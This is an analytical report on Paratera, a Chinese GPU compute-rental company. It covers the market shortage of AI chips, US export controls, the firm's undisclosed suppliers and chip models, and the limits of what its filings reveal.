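Yinfeng may not supply 48 servers, even though that number would imply a price close to the index. The index covers one-month rentals in November, while Yinfeng signed for three years in the summer, and its chips may not be H100s. The index is more useful for judging scale. At that price, the payments to Supplier H would rent about 2,000 H100s, and Customer A's would rent about 2,600. Long contracts usually come with a discount, so the same money could rent more chips.

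### Shortage next to idle machines

Sellers describe a severe shortage of advanced GPUs. 高's interviewees say customers queue for capacity and usually have to sign one- to three-year contracts to get the best training chips. Paratera had disclosed eight purchases of GPU servers by mid-June 2026 (杨, 2026, *需求激增刺激上游服务商，并行科技又披露GPU算力服务器采购计划，今年已多次购买*). The company warned investors that suppliers might deliver late or not in full.

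Yet many Chinese computing centres have trouble finding customers. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of similar GPUs on one fast network. Twenty local centres with 100 idle GPUs each can't replace one cluster of 2,000, because the links between cities are far too slow and the chips often differ. The centres could still run smaller jobs if someone finds customers and installs the right software.

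Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports on an industry conference where Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, also blamed timing and location. Demand peaks at certain hours, and few sellers offer cheaper rates at quiet times. Places with cheap electricity tend to have few local customers.

In *专访并行科技赵鸿冰* (尹, 2026), Zhao Hongbing, who runs Paratera's AI cloud, says some investors built centres mainly to obtain quotas of renewable electricity and had no plan for selling the computing. The article also quotes a local official who says new projects now generally need to show who will use them. Zhao has an interest in this account, since Paratera offers to run such centres for their owners. But he concedes that some old machines aren't worth saving, because customers get better value from new chips.

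An often-repeated estimate puts the utilisation of Chinese computing centres at only 20–30%, while Paratera reports 85–90% for its own GPUs. Such figures mean little without a definition of utilisation. Zheng distinguishes between the share of GPUs that are installed, the share that customers have rented, and the share doing useful work. Paratera's figure could therefore be true even if the figure for useful work is much lower.

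In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) challenge the idea that China's data centres stand empty. They tracked more than 1,000 sites for the research firm SemiAnalysis, totalling over 24 gigawatts of capacity. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, alone occupies about a fifth of the capacity delivered so far. They accept that vacancy is nonetheless high, which they attribute to the industry having built for many small customers before a few very large ones arrived.

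Their evidence concerns space and power in buildings, so it can't refute a low estimate of how heavily the chips are used. GPUs may sit idle even in a full building, and vacant space doesn't indicate idle GPUs because none are installed there. The evidence does make a general glut unlikely. The surplus seems to be mostly in older buildings and in small or outdated clusters, which do little to relieve the shortage that large AI companies face.

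### A small part of the market

Chinese companies spent 68 billion yuan on compute rental in the first quarter of 2026, 62% more than a year earlier, according to figures that 高 attributes to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. He doesn't name the CAICT publication. A Tencent manager gave the same growth rate at the November conference, but may have used the same source.

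Paratera's total revenue that quarter was 431 million yuan, or about 0.6% of the market. The true share is uncertain, partly because resale can inflate the market total. When Paratera rents a GPU from Yinfeng and rents it out again, both companies record revenue from the same machine. It is unclear whether the market estimate removes this double counting.

In the same figures, demand for AI computing grows by 417% and supply by 128%. The gap is consistent with what sellers report, but unmet demand is hard to measure. If a company asks five providers for the same 1,000 GPUs, its requests can be counted as demand for 5,000.

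Paratera also gets much of its own revenue from a few customers. Zhao counts more than 500 universities, 300 research institutes and 600 companies among its clients, but the five largest customers supplied 41% of revenue in 2025. At its maximum value, Customer A's contract would bring in about 360 million yuan a year, excluding 6% VAT. That is a third of Paratera's 2025 revenue and roughly a sixth of its annual revenue at the pace of the first nine months of 2026.

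## What do the filings show about chip supply under export controls?

Paratera's growth depends on buying or renting more GPUs, and the US has restricted sales of the best ones to China since 2022. Yet the company's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 list no risk from export controls or chip shortages. It has warned about late or incomplete deliveries only in announcements of particular purchases.

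### The US rules and China's response

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, that combined high computing speed with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which had slower links, for Chinese buyers.

The department tightened the rule on 17 October 2023, two weeks before Paratera's shares began trading in Beijing. It dropped the link-speed test and assessed chips on computing performance alone, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences too. Nvidia's next chip for China was the much slower H20. The US restricted the H20 too in April 2025, but said in July that it would grant licences.

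Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and in September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia made for China. In January 2026 the US agreed to consider licences for the faster H200 case by case. That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies to buy the H200 only when necessary, then approved some imports. So a US licence did not guarantee that a Chinese company could get the chips.

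A Chinese compute seller can keep renting out A800s that it bought before the 2023 US rule restricted them. But the US rules also cover transfers of restricted chips within China, so reselling those servers can require a licence even if importing them did not.

### The Entity List

Suppliers also need a licence to sell to organisations on the US Entity List. The US added the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the list in 2015, and those in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou in 2021. The October 2022 rules extended the restrictions on these seven centres to many chips made outside the US with American technology.

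A listing makes it harder for a centre to replace its machines with foreign ones, but doesn't by itself stop a Chinese company from buying computing time there. Paratera works with several national supercomputing centres but doesn't name them in its annual reports. It has subsidiaries in five of the seven cities, but that isn't evidence that it has contracts with the centres there.

Paratera does not report, among its major risks, that it or any subsidiary is on an export-control list. This is weak evidence that none of them is listed, because the risk section does not mention export controls at all. The filings alone can't establish whether any group company is listed, especially since the group keeps adding companies. Paratera's 2026 half-year report names four that were not in the 2025 annual report.

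### What Paratera told investors

CICC's September 2023 letter describes Paratera's risks over about ten pages. The risks include idle servers, a break with the supercomputing centres and a failed share sale, but not export controls. CICC also checked for important changes since the end of 2022, including major restrictions on imports and exports, and found no significant change.

That omission was easier to defend then because Paratera's business and its plans for the share sale still centred on supercomputing. Within weeks, the US had tightened its export controls and Paratera had begun buying AI servers in large numbers.

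By the time of 并行科技's 2024 annual report, the AI cloud was the company's largest product line. The report lists six continuing risks:

- falling behind as technology changes
- losing skilled staff
- leaking data
- backing the wrong research
- having its software copied
- misuse of power by the controlling shareholders

The first comes closest to chip supply, but it concerns how fast Paratera adapts to new hardware, not whether it can get any. Paratera also wrote that it faced no risk from changes in policy or regulation because China's system of supervision was increasingly complete. It didn't mention foreign rules.

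Paratera's plans for 2025 suggest that management was thinking about supply. The company said it would pursue "existing resources in the market" (市场存量的资源) and more supply channels for computing equipment, while adapting Chinese hardware to its platform. "Existing resources" could mean servers already in China or spare computing time that other owners want to sell. Either would help a company that had trouble getting new foreign chips, but also one that simply wanted to grow quickly.

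In the same report, Paratera tells investors that computing power is in short supply and that this makes Chinese chips more important. It presents the shortage as an industry trend, not as a threat to its own business.

Paratera's 2025 annual report repeats the six risks and the plan almost word for word. The company also reported no major change in its external operating environment, in a year when the US blocked and then reopened sales of the H20. But it discussed Chinese technology more emphatically, now describing the ability to work with it as an important part of a compute company's competitiveness.

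Paratera may not list export controls as a risk because it buys from dealers in China and treats export rules as the dealers' responsibility until a delivery fails. That would fit the warnings in its purchase announcements. But besides delaying deliveries, export controls could raise prices, cut off repairs or leave Paratera with older chips than its rivals.

### Server purchases and their sellers

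Paratera names its sellers when it reports hardware purchases that shareholders have approved. Its two latest annual reports list five of these deals.

| Announced | Value (million yuan) | Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2023 | 40 | 安擎 (Enginetech), 联创万通, 南京坤前 |
| 2 July 2024 | 127.9 | 山东正云, 有为信通, 国科欣翼 |
| 9 September 2024 | 115 | 中祥英, 长安计算 |
| 7 April 2025 | 222.95 | 浙江天极, 麦芒智讯 |
| 25 July 2025 | 71.5 | 山东正云 |

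All five were for AI servers, and the last also included storage and network switches. Paratera then disclosed further purchases of 305 million yuan between December 2025 and March 2026, and that September it announced a plan for up to 1,310 million yuan.

The five deals total 577 million yuan, about half of Paratera's net spending on investment in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because prices may include VAT and payments can fall in a different year. Still, Paratera probably bought much of the equipment in smaller purchases from sellers it doesn't name in these reports.

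Many of the sellers have names typical of IT dealers or firms that assemble systems from other companies' parts, but names are poor evidence, and Paratera doesn't describe the sellers' businesses. In its 2026 application to list in Hong Kong, Enginetech describes itself as a designer and manufacturer of AI computing equipment, so it is more than a dealer. But a server maker can install chips from different companies, so knowing the seller doesn't identify the GPU.

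Paratera withholds the names of its largest suppliers but reports its purchases from each to the cent, apparently without VAT. Adding 13%, the VAT rate for goods and equipment leasing, brings the second- and third-largest totals for 2024 to almost exactly 71.04 million and 68.25 million yuan. Such round numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence, so these two suppliers very probably sold or leased hardware to Paratera.

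The same calculation for Supplier A, the largest supplier in 2025, gives 469,637,790 yuan, again almost exactly. The hardware deals listed for that year total 294 million yuan, so if the 13% rate is right, at least 175 million yuan of Supplier A's business came from other contracts. These could be ordinary purchases that didn't need shareholder approval, or equipment leases.

### Which chips does Paratera use?

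Paratera doesn't name a GPU model in its descriptions of the five purchases. It calls the machines "AI computing servers", which could contain Nvidia chips, Chinese chips or both.

The best clue is a development project listed in Paratera's 2025 annual report. The company had finished adapting its monitoring software to work with DCGM, Nvidia's tool for tracking the health and workload of its GPUs. Paratera would have little reason to do this unless its platform included Nvidia chips. But DCGM works with many Nvidia GPU models, so the project doesn't show which ones are on the platform, and the chips could belong to Paratera or to its suppliers.

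The same entry mentions compatibility with ROCm, AMD's software for its GPUs. This could equally mean AMD hardware or accelerators from Hygon, a Chinese chip company whose software is closely related to ROCm.

Paratera's fixed assets had a book value of 313 million yuan at the end of 2023 and 1,986 million in September 2026. At least five-sixths of the later figure must therefore come from equipment added after 2023, when the stricter US rule was already in force. But dealers may have imported some of the chips before it took effect.

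Several lawful sources could explain these purchases, including stock imported before the restrictions, models that the US still allowed and Chinese chips. The filings contain no evidence that Paratera bought smuggled chips, and withholding a model name doesn't suggest that it did. But they don't trace its chips back far enough to show that all of them entered China lawfully. They also don't support claims that Paratera owns a particular number of H100s or has mostly switched to Chinese chips.

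### Why Paratera can withhold names

Chinese securities rules let listed companies withhold commercial secrets, including information about customers and suppliers, if publishing them could cause serious harm. Rules in force since July 2025 require companies to record what they withhold and send that record to the regulator and the exchange. Paratera adopted its own procedure for these exemptions in 2025.

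Paratera used such an exemption for its main customers and suppliers in both annual reports. In the 2026 half-year report, it ticked "no" when asked whether it had withheld any required information. That answer probably reflects the shorter format of half-year reports rather than greater openness, because Paratera withheld the names of Supplier H and Customer A that September.

Paratera may have good reasons for secrecy. When GPUs are scarce, a rival that learns who supplies Paratera can approach the same company and offer more. Customers may not want competitors to know how much computing they rent. A supplier might also refuse to sign if the contract would draw attention from US officials, even if its chips were legal.

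Paratera's auditor treated fixed assets as one of two areas needing special attention for 2025, because they made up 47% of total assets and most of the main equipment sat in other companies' data centres. It counted important machines on site, examined purchase contracts, invoices and delivery records, and asked major equipment suppliers to confirm their dealings with Paratera. This is good evidence that the machines exist and that Paratera paid for them, but an audit of the accounts doesn't establish whether a chip needed a US export licence.

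The risk to investors has grown as Paratera relies more on a few suppliers. The five largest provided 36% of its purchases in 2024 and 59% in 2025. As with Supplier H, investors can't check these companies' finances. Without knowing the chip models, investors also can't judge how soon the servers will become outdated or whether the manufacturer will repair them.

Paratera could reveal the chip model without naming the supplier. It could also give the share of its GPUs that are Chinese, or the share it could no longer replace with the same model. Investors would learn much more about supply risk from these disclosures, while competitors would get little help in finding its suppliers.

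Among other companies in the market, 行云科技 disclosed the number of servers in its rental. Hongjing answered the Shenzhen exchange's questions about its margins, which reveal little about where chips come from. Enginetech warns in its risk factors that regulatory changes and supply chain limits could reduce demand for its products. The warning is general, but Paratera's risk list has nothing similar.

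### Chinese chips

Chinese chips would make Paratera less dependent on US licences, but they can't simply replace Nvidia's. Engineers have to adapt and tune most AI software for other chips because it relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Training is particularly difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and a slow or unreliable connection delays them all.

Work that runs finished models is easier to move to different chips. Customers who pay by the token don't choose the hardware, so Paratera can adapt a model once and use it to serve many customers. Its 2025 strategy includes separating models from the hardware through standard interfaces, which would make switching chips easier.

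In 2025 Paratera invested 10 million yuan in Qingcheng Jizhi (清程极智), an AI infrastructure company, with the stated aim of speeding up the use of Chinese technology in AI computing. It also has the 2024 framework agreement with Huawei Cloud. But the 10 million yuan was less than 2% of what Paratera spent on investment that year. None of the 16 development projects in its annual report is specifically about Chinese chips, although two cover "other accelerators" alongside CPUs and GPUs.

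In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910 chips anywhere in the world could break US rules, because Huawei had probably developed or produced them with American technology and without the required licence. The warning matters most to companies that also need American suppliers. A Chinese compute rental company that buys only through domestic dealers is less directly exposed, though its suppliers may still be exposed.

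### Renting abroad

A Chinese company can also rent GPUs in a data centre in another country and use them over the internet. The chips never enter China, so nobody needs a licence to export them there. But the company faces limits on sending sensitive data abroad, and the foreign owner or its chip supplier could cut off access. Nvidia reportedly tightened its limits on such rentals in November 2026.

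The filings show little sign that Paratera has used this option on a large scale. Its 11 subsidiaries at the end of 2025 were all Chinese, and it put most of its own equipment in Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Customers outside China brought in only 240,000 yuan that year, about 0.02% of revenue. But these figures don't cover where its suppliers keep their machines. A Chinese supplier could provide foreign capacity under a domestic contract, and Paratera's published accounts would not show the difference.
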